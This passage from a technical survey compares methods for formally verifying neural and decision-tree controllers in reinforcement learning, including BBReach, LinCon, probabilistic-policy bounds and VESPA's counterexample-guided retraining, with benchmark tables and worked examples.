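| B1 | 2 | 35 | Proved, 2.7 s | Proved, 62 s |
| B2 | 2 | 10 | Proved, 3.2 s | Unknown, 4.7 s |
| B3 | 2 | 60 | Proved, 6.9 s | Proved, 32 s |
| B4 | 3 | 10 | Disproved, 0.2 s | Disproved, 4.6 s |
| B5 | 3 | 10 | Proved, 3.8 s | Proved, 74 s |
| Tora | 4 | 10 | Proved, 0.8 s | Proved, 19 s |
| ACC | 6 | 50 | Proved, 4.5 s | Proved, 1,980 s |

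Polar settled all seven cases in under seven seconds each. It proved that the B2 controller reaches its goal from a starting set of 0.7 to 0.9 in both variables, the same set on which Polar's error bounds grew quickly in Tian and colleagues' example. A white-box tool can therefore handle B2, and the example shows what can happen with an unfavourable network. Wang and colleagues developed Polar, so they had an incentive to find good settings for it, and they also tuned the other tools' settings for each benchmark.

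Most of the networks in this table are small, with two or three layers of 20 neurons. The LinCon experiments include larger ones. In those experiments, Polar took 5 seconds to prove the B2 property for a tanh network with two layers of 20 neurons, but did not finish for one with three layers of 100. For B1, its time rose from 17 to 125 seconds between the same two sizes. BBReach's running time, like Trainify's, hardly depends on the size of the network. Its results also depend less on the weights, which affect the analysis only through the network's actions.

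The measurements support the claim about BBReach most clearly for large networks and for networks whose weights happen to make Taylor-model analysis fail. For small networks on these seven tasks, a designer who trains a few ordinary controllers and runs Polar on each has a good chance of getting a quick proof without restricting the policy.

### Choosing the width of the boxes

With a coarse grid, the analysis needs fewer cuts and queries and has fewer boxes to merge, but the controller must use the same action over a larger region. How coarse the grid can be depends on the task. In the LinCon paper, Tian and colleagues started with a single box and added more until a controller with one constant action per box reached a preset reward. B1 needed 4 boxes and B2 needed 100.

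If the 100 boxes for B2 form a 10 × 10 grid over the range from −2 to 2, each box is 0.4 wide. The starting set then crosses one grid line in each dimension, so the first step needs only four network queries. Even the coarsest mountain car grid in the 2021 experiments was far finer. BBReach can use wide boxes because they limit only the choice of actions. In the earlier methods, wide boxes also made the proof less precise, because the Kripke structure treated all states in the same box as one.

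Once the current set is much larger than a single box, narrower boxes quickly increase the amount of computation. Halving all the widths then multiplies the number of pieces by up to 2ⁿ, which is 4 for B2 and 64 for ACC. Smaller pieces also tighten the Taylor models of the dynamics, but the program could do this without changing the grid by cutting its boxes more finely.

### What BBReach does not offer

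BBReach uses a uniform grid and does not use counterexamples to refine it. If a controller needs precise actions only near the goal, the designer has to narrow the intervals everywhere or accept coarse actions near the goal. Trainify can split individual boxes, although it does not always split them in a useful direction.

An inconclusive result is easier to investigate in BBReach than in Trainify, which retrains the controller after every refinement. In BBReach, the designer can merge fewer boxes or divide the starting set into smaller parts, which removes some of the overestimate without changing the controller. But if the controller really does enter the unsafe region, BBReach has no procedure for repairing it, so the designer has to change the reward, the grid or the training and start again.

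BBReach also verifies a narrower range of properties than Trainify. It checks whether the system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps, which ranged from 10 to 60 in Wang and colleagues' versions of these tasks. It has no equivalent of the temporal logic formulas that Trainify could use to prove that B1 stays within its limits forever. Trainify's graph is finite, but BBReach's boxes can take any position, so its computation may keep producing new sets indefinitely.

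Reachability analysis can sometimes also prove safety without a time limit. If all the boxes at one step lie inside those of an earlier step, every later state must stay within the sets already computed, because the controller's action depends only on the current state. It is then enough to prove that those sets are safe. Merging makes this harder to achieve because it keeps enlarging sets that need to fit inside earlier ones.

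## LinCon: a linear control law in each box

BBReach's controllers apply one action throughout each box, so they need narrow boxes wherever the best action changes quickly. In LinCon, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, Tian and colleagues gave each box its own linear control law, so the action also depends on where in the box the state lies.

### A network that outputs coefficients

LinCon trains what its developers call a piecewise linear decision neural network. It begins with the same abstraction layer as BBReach, so the trainable layers receive only the bounds of the box that contains the state. Instead of an action, they output a constant b and one coefficient for each of the n state variables. A final step combines these numbers with the exact state:

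a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

Strictly speaking, the constant makes this law affine rather than linear. If the controller sets several actions, each action has its own law. The quadrotor in LinCon's experiments has 12 state variables and three actions, so its network outputs 3 × (12 + 1) = 39 numbers.

The combination step is part of the network, which still takes in a state and outputs an action, so the learning algorithm does not need to change. LinCon uses DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that the 2021 method also used. Because the control law produces a real number, LinCon does not suit tasks where the controller picks from a short list of actions, such as left, right and no force.

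After training, a program runs the network on one state from each box and records the coefficients, which takes less than 0.05 seconds. The recorded laws give the same action as the network in every state, so the verifier no longer needs the network. The linear laws that Zhu, Xiong and colleagues derived from a trained network in 2019 only approximated that network.

### Four laws for the benchmark B2

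Tian and colleagues illustrate the method with B2, where both variables again start between 0.7 and 0.9. The controller has to bring x₁ to between −0.3 and 0.1 and x₂ to between −0.35 and 0.05. One cut per dimension divides the state space into four boxes, and training produced these laws, rounded to three decimals:

| x₁ | x₂ | Action |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 | −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂ |
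| −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −0.204 − 1.801x₁ − 1.868x₂ |
| 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | −0.275 − 1.888x₁ − 1.934x₂ |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂ |

The whole starting region lies in the last box, where the law gives an action of −2.99 at the corner (0.7, 0.7) and −3.76 at (0.9, 0.9). If each box had a constant action instead, the controller would have to apply one value to the entire region, or the designer would have to divide it.

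The four laws are very similar, and their differences have little effect in a calculation with B2's dynamics. With control steps of 0.2 time units, a system that starts at (0.8, 0.8) enters the goal region during the ninth step, whether each box uses its own law or the last law applies everywhere.

The action can jump where two boxes meet, but here the jumps are at most 0.24. If a controller approximated the same laws with constant actions on boxes 0.4 wide, its action would jump by 0.7 to 0.8 at every border. To test whether the jumps make LinCon's controllers fragile, Tian and colleagues trained ten controllers per task and added normally distributed noise to the state at 100 levels. As the noise grew, the rewards fell about as fast as those of ordinary networks. LinCon's controllers lack the protection against small noise that Trainify's controllers got from constant actions, because their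 actions respond to every error in the measured state.

The formula also does not limit the size of the action. Near the corner (2, 2), the last law gives almost −8. If a motor could not go below −5, the true controller would have an extra border where the motor reaches its limit, and this border would not follow the grid.

### The closed loop as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton models a system that changes continuously most of the time but occasionally jumps. It consists of differential equations for the continuous changes, conditions under which a jump may happen, and formulas for the new values after the jump. Tools for analysing such models existed long before neural controllers became common.

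Any closed loop like those in these benchmarks can take this form. The variables are the state s, the current action a and a clock t. Between two decisions, the state follows ṡ = f(s, a), the action stays constant and the clock runs. When the clock reaches the length δ of a control step, a jump sets the action to π(s), the policy's output for the current state, and resets the clock to zero. The clock starts at δ, so the first decision comes immediately.

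Standard tools for hybrid automata cannot process π(s) when it is an ordinary network, so Polar and similar tools enclose it in a Taylor model. LinCon instead replaces the single jump with one jump per box, each with a linear control law. For B2, the first of the four jumps sets a to −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂ and t to 0 when t = 0.2 and both variables lie between −2 and 0.

Tian and colleagues prove that this automaton has exactly the same runs as the closed loop with the network. Both start in the same state. At each decision the state lies in exactly one box, so only one jump is possible, and its formula gives the same action as the network. Until the next decision, both follow the same differential equations with the same action, so they reach the same next state, and the argument repeats from there.

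In the paper's drawing of the automaton for B2, neighbouring boxes share their borders, so a state exactly on a border may follow either of two laws. The drawn automaton includes every run of the real system plus a few extra ones, so a proof about it would still hold for the real system.

LinCon passes the automaton to Flow*, a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations with Taylor models. A linear law is well suited to this technique, because inserting it into a polynomial gives another polynomial of the same degree and adds no error apart from rounding. In B2, for example, the action is the rate of change of x₂, so the first control step changes x₂ to

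x₂ + 0.2a = −0.059 − 0.380x₁ + 0.611x₂.

Over the starting region, this lies between 0.026 and 0.225. Using only the range of the action, from −3.76 to −2.99, would give an interval from −0.051 to 0.302, which is almost 80% wider, because it would not account for the fact that a high x₂ comes with a strongly negative action.

The equivalence applies to the model, but the computed sets are still over-approximations because Flow* has to enclose the nonlinear dynamics and loses precision at the jumps. Chen, Althoff and Immler (2017), in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, explain that Flow* over-approximates the part of the reachable set that meets a jump's condition, then combines the results into a box or a parallelotope. When the current set spans several grid boxes, this step can discard some of the link between the current state and the initial one, much as merging does in BBReach. LinCon therefore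 benefits from few boxes, and with a single box the set never crosses a border.

### How many boxes the controllers needed

Tian and colleagues compared linear laws with constant actions by adding boxes until the trained controller reached a preset reward:

| Task | State variables | Boxes with linear laws | Boxes with constant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| CartPole | 4 | 16 | 254 |
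| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 |

The reduction occurs because, when the ideal action varies smoothly with the state, halving the width of the boxes halves the largest error of a constant action but cuts that of a well-chosen linear law to about a quarter. If the ideal law is nearly linear, one box is enough.

The exact counts deserve less weight than the general pattern, because they depend on reward thresholds that the paper does not list and on how well each training run went. For B2, training needed four boxes, each with its own law, to pass the threshold, although a single law could steer at least one typical start to the goal just as quickly. With constant actions, CartPole needed 254 boxes. Since 254 is 2 × 127, a uniform grid of that size would need at least 127 intervals in one dimension and at most two in each of the others. Boxes of different sizes are more likely, but Tian and colleagues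 do not explain how they divided the space.

LinCon uses the reward to judge when the grid is fine enough, whereas Trainify refines its grid when a property fails. LinCon's rule takes much less computation because it requires no verification during training. It also keeps the number of boxes as low as good performance allows, which suits Flow*. However, a controller can earn enough reward and still fail the property, as Trainify's tests on B2 showed for ordinary networks. LinCon has no procedure for that case. The designer could add boxes, but the method does not indicate where, and the new controller might still be unsafe.

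*Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, by Wabartha and Pineau, uses a small, adjustable number of linear laws so that people can understand the controller's decisions, rather than for formal verification. The paper reports a trade-off between interpretability and performance.

### What LinCon verified

The main experiment covered eight tasks: B1 to B5, Tora, CartPole and the quadrotor. For each of the first six, Tian and colleagues used four network configurations of different sizes and activation functions, and for the other two they used one each. This gives 26 cases. As with BBReach, they trained ordinary networks for the rival tools, so the tools analysed different controllers. LinCon proved the property in all 26 cases, Polar in 20 and Verisig 2.0 in nine. The table gives the times in seconds for successful proofs, on one processor core:

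| Task | LinCon | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2.1–2.6 | 3–125 (3 of 4 proved) | 45–413 (2 of 4) |
| B2 | 0.6 | 3–5 (2 of 4) | None |
| B3 | 2.7–3.6 | 8–91 | 36–357 (2 of 4) |
| B4 | 1.4–1.5 | 2–27 | 7–114 (2 of 4) |
| B5 | 3.2–3.3 | 7–157 | 157–1,443 (2 of 4) |
| Tora | 1.6–1.8 | 30–53 (3 of 4) | 69 (1 of 4) |
| CartPole | 151 | Not finished | Not finished |
| Quadrotor | 1,054 | Not finished | Not finished |

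Verisig 2.0 produced no proof for 17 networks, 12 of which are ReLU networks that it does not accept. It proved nine of the 14 networks it could process. The comparison with Polar is more informative because Polar accepts every network in the experiment.

LinCon's headline speedup of 438 times over Verisig 2.0 comes from the largest network for B5, which has four layers of 200 neurons. LinCon took 3.29 seconds, and Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds on one core. On 20 cores, Verisig 2.0 took 191 seconds, which reduces the speedup to 58 times. Polar took 157 seconds on one core. The gap was much smaller for the small ReLU networks for B1 and B4, which Polar verified in 3 and 2 seconds, about 1.4 times as long as LinCon took.

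Network size explains most of this spread, as it did in Trainify's experiments. All three tools use Flow* for the dynamics, but LinCon's hybrid automaton contains only the extracted laws. If the B1 controllers used the single box from the box count, each of the four networks, from two layers of 20 neurons to three layers of 100, would reduce to three numbers. The four controllers would then differ only slightly in their coefficients, which would explain why their verification times are almost equal.

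LinCon's reachable sets were much tighter than Polar's on B2 and Tora. On Tora, Verisig 2.0 stopped early because its computed range of actions had reached 10⁷. On the other four standard benchmarks (B1, B3, B4 and B5), all three tools computed reachable sets close to the simulated runs.

On CartPole, both competing tools stopped early, after 20 steps, while LinCon finished in 151 seconds. Polar also failed on three other CartPole networks. But the starting region was far smaller than in Gymnasium's version. The pole's angle started between 0.02 and 0.021 radians, and the paper's settings fixed the other three variables at 0.02.

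It is also unclear what the CartPole proof guarantees. Tian and colleagues trained the controller to keep the angle within ±0.2 radians, but their list of settings gives the same range as part of the unsafe region, together with a cart velocity between 26 and 29. Taken literally, the proof would only rule out an implausibly fast cart under a nearly upright pole, so the settings probably contain a misprint.

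CartPole remains difficult for tools that analyse ordinary networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools and lists one successful proof for its version of the task. The tool CORA produced it after shrinking each starting interval to 40% of its width.

### What the quadrotor result means

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, by far the most of any task in this line of work up to LinCon. They are three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rates of rotation. The controller has to climb from a height between 0.35 and 0.4 to above 0.6. LinCon computed a tight set of reachable states for 15 control steps in 1,054 seconds. Polar and Verisig 2.0 completed two steps before reaching a two-hour time limit. On three further networks, Polar completed only a few steps in 12 hours.

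The grid for this task has only one box. The abstraction layer therefore gives the same output in every state, so the trainable layers produce constant coefficients. With three layers of 64 neurons, the network has more than 12,000 weights and biases, but they determine only the 39 numbers of one affine law. The grid has no effect on the controller, and Flow* has no box borders to handle.

Engineers have long controlled quadrotors with laws of this kind, and Flow* had already analysed one in 2017. The competition that Chen and colleagues describe used the same 12 equations with hand-written controllers for height, roll and pitch. The height controller, for instance, sets the total thrust to

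F = mg − 10(x₃ − u₁) + 3x₆

where mg is the weight, x₃ the height, u₁ the desired height and x₆ the vertical velocity. The other two are just as simple, and all three are affine in the state. Flow* enclosed five seconds of flight in 12 seconds of computation. These controllers acted continuously, whereas LinCon's changes its action only at the control steps, so the two problems are not identical. But the earlier result shows that 12 dimensions alone did not put the quadrotor out of reach once the controller was affine.

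Nor did they put it out of reach for ordinary networks. Tian and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally verified the quadrotor for more than ten steps "under various decision networks". But Huang and colleagues had reported 50 steps when they introduced Polar in 2021. They also varied the network from two to five layers and from 64 to 200 neurons per layer, and Polar proved in every case that the quadrotor reached its target at the 50th step. The following runs all use the same equations for the quadrotor. The starting width applies to each of the three positions and three velocities, while the other six variables start at zero:

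| Source | Tool | Controller | Starting width | Covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Flow* | Hand-written affine laws | 0.8 | 5 s of flight | 12 s |
| Huang and colleagues | Polar | Network, 3 × 64 | 0.8 | 50 steps | 1,271 s |
| Tian and colleagues | LinCon | One affine law | 0.05 | 15 steps | 1,054 s |
| Tian and colleagues | Polar | Network, 3 × 64 | 0.05 | 2 steps | Stopped after 2 hours |
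| Sasaki and colleagues | CORA | Network, 3 × 64 | 0.8 | 50 steps | 33 s |

The computers and the exact goals differ, so small differences in time mean little. But the two Polar rows make it unlikely that dimension was the obstacle. Polar covered 25 times as many steps in the 2021 experiment as in the LinCon experiment, from starting intervals 16 times as wide. For intervals 0.1 wide, twice the width in the LinCon experiment, it needed only about four minutes for 50 steps.

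The most likely cause is the networks' weights. Huang and colleagues trained their own networks, which use the sigmoid activation function, while those in the LinCon experiment use tanh and come from reinforcement learning. In a separate test, Tian and colleagues found that starting training from larger weights made Verisig 2.0 much less precise on five of six benchmarks. Polar's failure on their quadrotor networks is therefore evidence that ordinary training can produce controllers that are very hard to verify. LinCon avoids this risk because its verifier never has to enclose a network's output.

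The controller used only one box, so the result does not show that a grid can cover 12 dimensions. Cutting each dimension just once would create 2¹² = 4,096 boxes. One box was enough because a single affine law could gain about 0.2 units of height from a small starting region. If a manoeuvre required different laws in different parts of the state space, the number of boxes could again grow exponentially with the number of dimensions the designer has to divide. CartPole, with 16 boxes in four dimensions, is the hardest test of the piecewise design among the four tasks with published box counts.

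## Policies that choose at random: bounding the probability of failure

The methods so far rely on the controller giving one definite action in each state, and Trainify's model allows only one action per box. But many reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, normally train a network that outputs a probability for each action, and the controller picks an action at random according to those probabilities. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such policies help against adversaries, break symmetries and manage trade-offs. For example, an opponent can learn to exploit a predictable player. Two identical robots that always give way to each other at a doorway will wait forever, but if they choose at random, one will soon go first.

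The last layer of such a network usually computes a score zᵢ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of action i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The probability of each action is never exactly zero, so every sequence of actions can occur. In CartPole, the controller could by bad luck push the cart the same way at every step until the pole falls. Practically no policy of this kind, however good, can guarantee that the pole never falls, so it is more useful to ask how likely a fall is.

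An engineer could avoid the question by having the controller always take its most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes an earlier tool that does this. But that tool verifies a different controller from the one that was trained, and the two robots may get stuck at the doorway again.

The answer also depends on how long the system runs. A policy that fails with probability 0.001 at every step, whatever happened before, fails within 100 steps with a probability of about 10% and within 1,000 steps with a probability of about 63%. Given unlimited time, it is certain to fail. The verifier therefore fixes a number of steps k. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a) the state that follows. The probability Fₖ(s) of reaching an unsafe state within k steps is 1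 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise F₀(s) = 0, and for larger k

Fₖ(s) = sum over all actions a of π(a | s) · Fₖ₋₁(T(s, a)).

For a single starting state and a small k, a computer can evaluate this formula directly. A region is again harder to handle because it contains infinitely many starting states, each with its own action probabilities.

### Bounding the probabilities after training

Bacci and Parker's 2020 method handled a simpler kind of chance, in which the network chose its actions deterministically but an action could fail to take effect. They modelled the closed loop as a Markov decision process (MDP), a finite graph in which each step is a choice between options followed by a random draw whose probabilities depend on the option chosen. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually makes this choice. Bacci and Parker instead used it to represent uncertainty, such as where in a region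 the state lies, and assumed the worst option.

The probabilities in a probabilistic policy vary within a region, so the 2022 method uses an interval MDP. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) defines this as an MDP with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. The true probabilities can be any numbers within these bounds that add up to 1.

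Bacci and Parker find the bounds by analysing the network's weights with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. They encode each ReLU neuron as a few linear constraints and a variable that is 1 if the neuron passes its input on and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there are two actions, right and left. The probability of right is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score for right minus the score for left. If the optimiser finds that d lies between 0.4 and 1.4 throughout a region, the probability of right lies between 0.60 and 0.80, and the probability of left between 0.20 and 0.40.

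Now suppose the chance of a later failure is at most 0.01 after a move to the right and at most 0.10 after a move to the left. The worst case gives left as much probability as its interval allows:

0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.046

Robust value iteration repeats this calculation for every region, working backwards from the last step. The model checkers PRISM and Storm both implement it.

When the interval for an action's probability is too wide, the program splits the region and bounds the probabilities in each part separately. If d runs from 0.4 to 0.9 in one half and from 0.9 to 1.4 in the other, the probability of choosing left is at most 0.29 in the second half, and the bound on the probability of failure there falls to 0.036. The first half keeps its bound of 0.046, but that bound no longer applies to runs that pass only through the second half.

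The result is an upper bound on the true failure probability for every state in the starting region. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the bounds for k − 1 steps are correct, and take any state s in a region. Its true action probabilities lie within the computed intervals, and each of its successors lies in a region whose bound is correct. The true probability of failing within k steps is therefore at most the maximum that the program computes.

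### Exact probabilities from decision units

Splitting only narrows the intervals, and each new region requires another analysis of the network. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, name this as one of two main obstacles, along with state explosion, the rapid growth of the model as it covers more steps.

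They address the first obstacle as the Shanghai group usually does, by training the network on boxes, which they call decision units. A single black-box query then returns the exact action probabilities for all the states in a unit, so each interval shrinks to one number and an ordinary MDP is enough.

This also makes the model simpler to build. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that interval MDPs generally take more computation than plain ones because a program has to find both ends of each interval. Bacci and Parker have to optimise over the whole network to find them.

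The exact action probabilities do not make the final result exact, because the verifier still doesn't know where in a unit the state lies. An invented example shows the effect. A cart stands on a track from 0 to 3 and fails if it leaves the track at either end. "Right" moves it by 0.7 and "left" by −0.7. There are three decision units, with these action probabilities:

| Unit | Positions | Right | Left |
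|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 to 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The cart starts somewhere in B, and the verifier has to bound the probability that it leaves the track within two steps. The verifier works backwards, starting with the last step. A cart in C that moves right ends up between 2.7 and 3.7. It may have left the track, so the verifier counts the move as a failure, which gives C a bound of 0.1. A cart in A may likewise leave the track if it moves left, so A has a bound of 0.2. No single step from B leads off the track, so B has a bound of 0.

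With two steps to go, a cart in B that moves right lands between 1.7 and 2.7, in either B or C. If it moves left, it lands between 0.3 and 1.3, in either A or B. The MDP has one option for each combination:

| Unit after right | Unit after left | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| C | A | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| C | B | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| B | A | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| B | B | 0 |

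The upper bound is the highest of these values, 0.14, but no real cart is that likely to fail. Two moves to the right take a cart off the track only if it starts at 1.6 or above, and two moves to the left only if it starts below 1.4. The true probability of failure is therefore 0.06 for starts at 1.6 or above, 0.08 for starts below 1.4, and zero in between. For example, a cart that starts at 1.5 moves to 2.2 in C or 0.8 in A, and a second step in the same direction does not take it off the track. The model does not keep these exact positions, so it adds 0.06 and 0.08 even though no single starting position can lead to both failures.

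The verifier can remove this error without retraining the network or querying it again. If it splits the starting unit at 1.5 and tracks the exact intervals in which the cart can land, the left half gets a bound of 0.08 and the right half 0.06, so the overall bound is 0.08, the true maximum. Both halves belong to unit B, so the verifier can reuse the action probabilities already computed for that unit.

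An ordinary network would add uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. If the verifier could bound each probability in the table only to within 0.1, the bound for the uncut units would rise from 0.14 to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. Part of that increase could reflect a real increase in risk, since an ordinary network may reach those values somewhere in the unit. A network trained on decision units keeps its probabilities constant within each unit, which rules out those values but also prevents it from becoming more cautious as the cart approaches the edge of a unit.

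### Reusing abstract states

Tracking exact intervals is precise but takes a lot of computation. With two actions, each interval has at least two successors, so there can be about a million intervals after 20 steps. If a unit's border also splits every successor in two, as happens in the first step from B, there can be about 10¹².

BBReach limits this growth by merging neighbouring boxes, but a verifier that computes probabilities has to merge more carefully. If it merges a box from which failure is likely with one from which failure is unlikely, the merged box and every path through it get the higher bound.

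Yang and colleagues instead reuse abstract states based on the decision units, and report that this greatly reduces state explosion. In the extreme case, a verifier would keep one abstract state per unit and replace each successor with the whole units it touches. The cart's model would then have three states on the track and one for failure, no matter how many steps it covered. That model gave 0.14 instead of 0.08, so reuse can reduce precision. Less drastic rules would reuse an existing abstract state only if it is not much larger than the new one.

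Probabilistic model checking of the finished MDP gives two types of upper bound on the probability of becoming unsafe. According to the paper's abstract, this approach produced tighter bounds over longer time horizons than the state-of-the-art method in experiments, and did so more easily and efficiently. The abstract gives no figures and does not name the other method, which is most likely Bacci and Parker's from 2022.

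This outcome is plausible, because exact action probabilities remove one source of overestimation at every step, and the effect accumulates over many steps. It is harder to judge how much of the improvement comes from better verification. If each method had its own network, as in the BBReach and LinCon experiments, the new method's controllers may have been safer, and any sound verifier could have found a smaller bound on their probability of failure.

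### When the upper bound is too high

An upper bound of 0.14 on the probability of failure proves that a policy meets a limit of 0.2, but not that it breaks a limit of 0.1. Proving that requires a lower bound above 0.1. Vinzent and colleagues compute both kinds of bound, but for a different kind of system. In their benchmarks, the policy is deterministic, its actions have random outcomes, and all state variables are integers.

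Their method collects paths that lead to failure, checks that real runs can follow them, and adds up their probabilities. It also checks that all the paths can begin in the same state. The cart's model would fail this second check because its two paths off the track are both real but share no starting position. When this check fails, the method refines the abstraction by separating the starting states, much as the cut at 1.5 does.

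In one benchmark, a policy stacks four blocks that sometimes drop, and it fails if too many end up on the table. In 18 seconds, the method bounded one network's probability of failure between 0.37 and 0.41. These bounds cover runs of any length, whereas the methods of Bacci and Parker and of Yang and colleagues cover only a fixed number of steps. The analysis finished in 16 of 32 cases. In ten of the others, it reached its limit of 12 hours or 4 GB of memory when it had only narrowed the probability to between 0.1 and 1.

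For systems with finitely many states, a model checker can also compute the failure probability exactly instead of bounding it. Gross and Spieker include every action that the policy takes with nonzero probability. The policy and its environment then form a Markov chain, in which each state fixes the probabilities of the next states and no choice of action is left open. The model checker has to query the network in every reachable state, however, which is impossible in a continuous state space unless the network gives the same output throughout each box.

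Checking properties beyond failure within k steps would take more computation. Marzari and colleagues explain that to check a temporal logic formula, the verifier combines the MDP with an automaton for the formula, and that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original system.

### Chance in the system itself

In both Bacci and Parker's 2022 method and the 2025 method, only the policy is random, and each action has a definite result. Decision units would help less if the system itself were random. Suppose a move to the right takes the cart either 0.6 or 0.8 along the track, with equal probability. From 1.1 the cart never reaches unit C in one step, from 1.25 it does half the time, and from 1.5 it always does. The probability of moving from B to C therefore ranges from 0 to 1 within unit B, even though the action is the same throughout. The transition probabilities are then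 intervals again, and only smaller boxes can narrow them.

Interval MDPs are a common tool for such systems, and recent work has reduced the memory they need. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, 2026) estimates the intervals from observed transitions, assuming known limits on how quickly the dynamics vary from state to state. It also assumes that, given the current state, chance affects each coordinate of the next state independently, so it can estimate the probabilities for each coordinate separately. With four coordinates and ten possible ranges for each, this means 40 probabilities per box and action instead of 10,000. In tests that included a pendulum and a four-dimensional robot model, the method needed up to 23 times less memory than a leading method without this separation, and it guaranteed a probability of success up to 25 percentage points higher.

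## VESPA, Reintrainer and ReachECO: using counterexamples to change the policy

BBReach and LinCon have no way to repair a controller that fails its check, and Trainify responds to a failure by splitting boxes. Three other tools keep the form of the policy and use the failed proof to change its actions. VESPA, which König and colleagues released in November 2026, retrains a decision tree from states that lead to a violation. Reintrainer, a 2024 tool from Nanjing University, changes the reward used to train an ordinary neural network. ReachECO, also from November 2026, overwrites individual actions without retraining.

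### Decision trees as learned grids

A decision tree picks an action through a series of comparisons, each between one variable and a threshold. States with the same results reach the same leaf and get the same action, so each leaf covers a box of states. For the mountain car, a tree with one comparison could push left if the velocity is below 0 and right otherwise. This tree has only two boxes, yet every push is in the direction of travel and adds energy.

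The trees in VESPA's experiments have a depth of at most seven, so they divide the state space into at most 2⁷ = 128 boxes. The coarsest grid that the 2021 method used for mountain car had 25,200 boxes. Training also sets the borders between boxes, so a tree can have many small boxes where the best action changes often and a few large ones elsewhere.

Decision trees are harder to train than networks, because slightly shifting a threshold usually changes no action, so the training algorithm can't tell which way to adjust it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a network first and then fits a tree to imitate it. Its algorithm, VIPER, gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of future reward. For CartPole, the paper proposes a proof that covers ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the dynamics.

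Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that a tree fitted to a trained network can perform much worse than the network. Their method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly with PPO. It rounds each comparison in the tree to yes or no when choosing an action, but ignores the rounding when computing how to adjust the thresholds, so that small changes to them have an effect. The policy is a tree throughout training and needs no conversion at the end. VESPA accepts any tree of this kind, and its main experiments start from SYMPOL trees.

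### Following sets of states through the tree

VESPA's verifier works much like BBReach, but in discrete time and with the tree's leaves instead of grid boxes. It uses interval arithmetic and rounds every bound outwards, so its proofs, unlike Trainify's, don't depend on a numerical optimiser.

Unlike BBReach, VESPA never merges neighbouring boxes. It drops a box only if another box with the same action contains it, which loses no precision but lets the number of boxes grow quickly.

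Boxes also lose the link between position and velocity, which matters for the mountain car. Suppose the car is at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4 and pushes right at full throttle. By the equations in *Verisig*, its velocity after one step is 0.0021 if it started at the left end and 0.0006 if at the right end. The possible states after the step lie almost exactly on a straight line between these two outcomes. The smallest box around that line also contains a slow car at the left end and a fast one at the right end, neither of which can occur.

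VESPA can therefore use zonotopes, symmetric shapes whose sides may slant, so that a thin zonotope can follow such a line. But cutting a zonotope along a leaf's border usually leaves a shape that is no longer a zonotope, and the program has to enclose it in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues used zonotopes for the mountain car but boxes for CartPole, because the CartPole trees switch actions often and the errors from cutting zonotopes would dominate.

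### Starting training where the proof failed

A state in which the pole has already fallen is useless for training, since no action can recover from it. VESPA therefore records the actions that led to each box. When a box leaves the safe range, VESPA takes the part outside the range and undoes the recorded actions one by one. For example, going back ten steps from a first violation at step 64 gives a region of states at step 54, where a different action may still help.

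König and colleagues chose ten steps for CartPole after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14. For the mountain car, the property is that the car reaches p ≥ 0.45 within 200 steps. A failure appears only at the last step, but its cause often lies near the beginning, so the program goes back all 200 steps.

Training then continues with PPO for 100,000 steps. Each episode starts from a state drawn from the distribution

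(1 − p) · D₀ + (p / m) · (U₁ + … + Uₘ)

where D₀ is the usual distribution of starting states, Uᵢ is the uniform distribution over the i-th of m traced-back regions, and p = 0.5. Every region has the same chance of selection whatever its size, so a tiny region that ordinary training would almost never visit gets as many episodes as a large one. The other half of the episodes start as usual, which keeps the tree from forgetting what it already does well. An episode that starts at step 54 runs only for the remaining 146 steps. In CartPole, the first unsafe state also costs 100 points.

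*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) also trains on counterexamples, but it samples points near them instead of going back to earlier steps. It can do this because it trains a certificate function alongside the controller. The certificate reduces safety over a whole run to conditions that the verifier can check one step at a time. VESPA has no certificate, so it has to look for the cause of a failure in earlier steps.

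After each round, VESPA verifies the new tree and compares it with the old one. It keeps the new tree only if the proof reaches at least as many steps, in CartPole, or covers a larger share of the starting positions, in the mountain car. Otherwise it discards the new tree and retrains the old one with a different random seed. Unlike in Trainify, a round of training therefore cannot undo earlier progress, though the measured safety may stop rising.

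### What the counterexamples added

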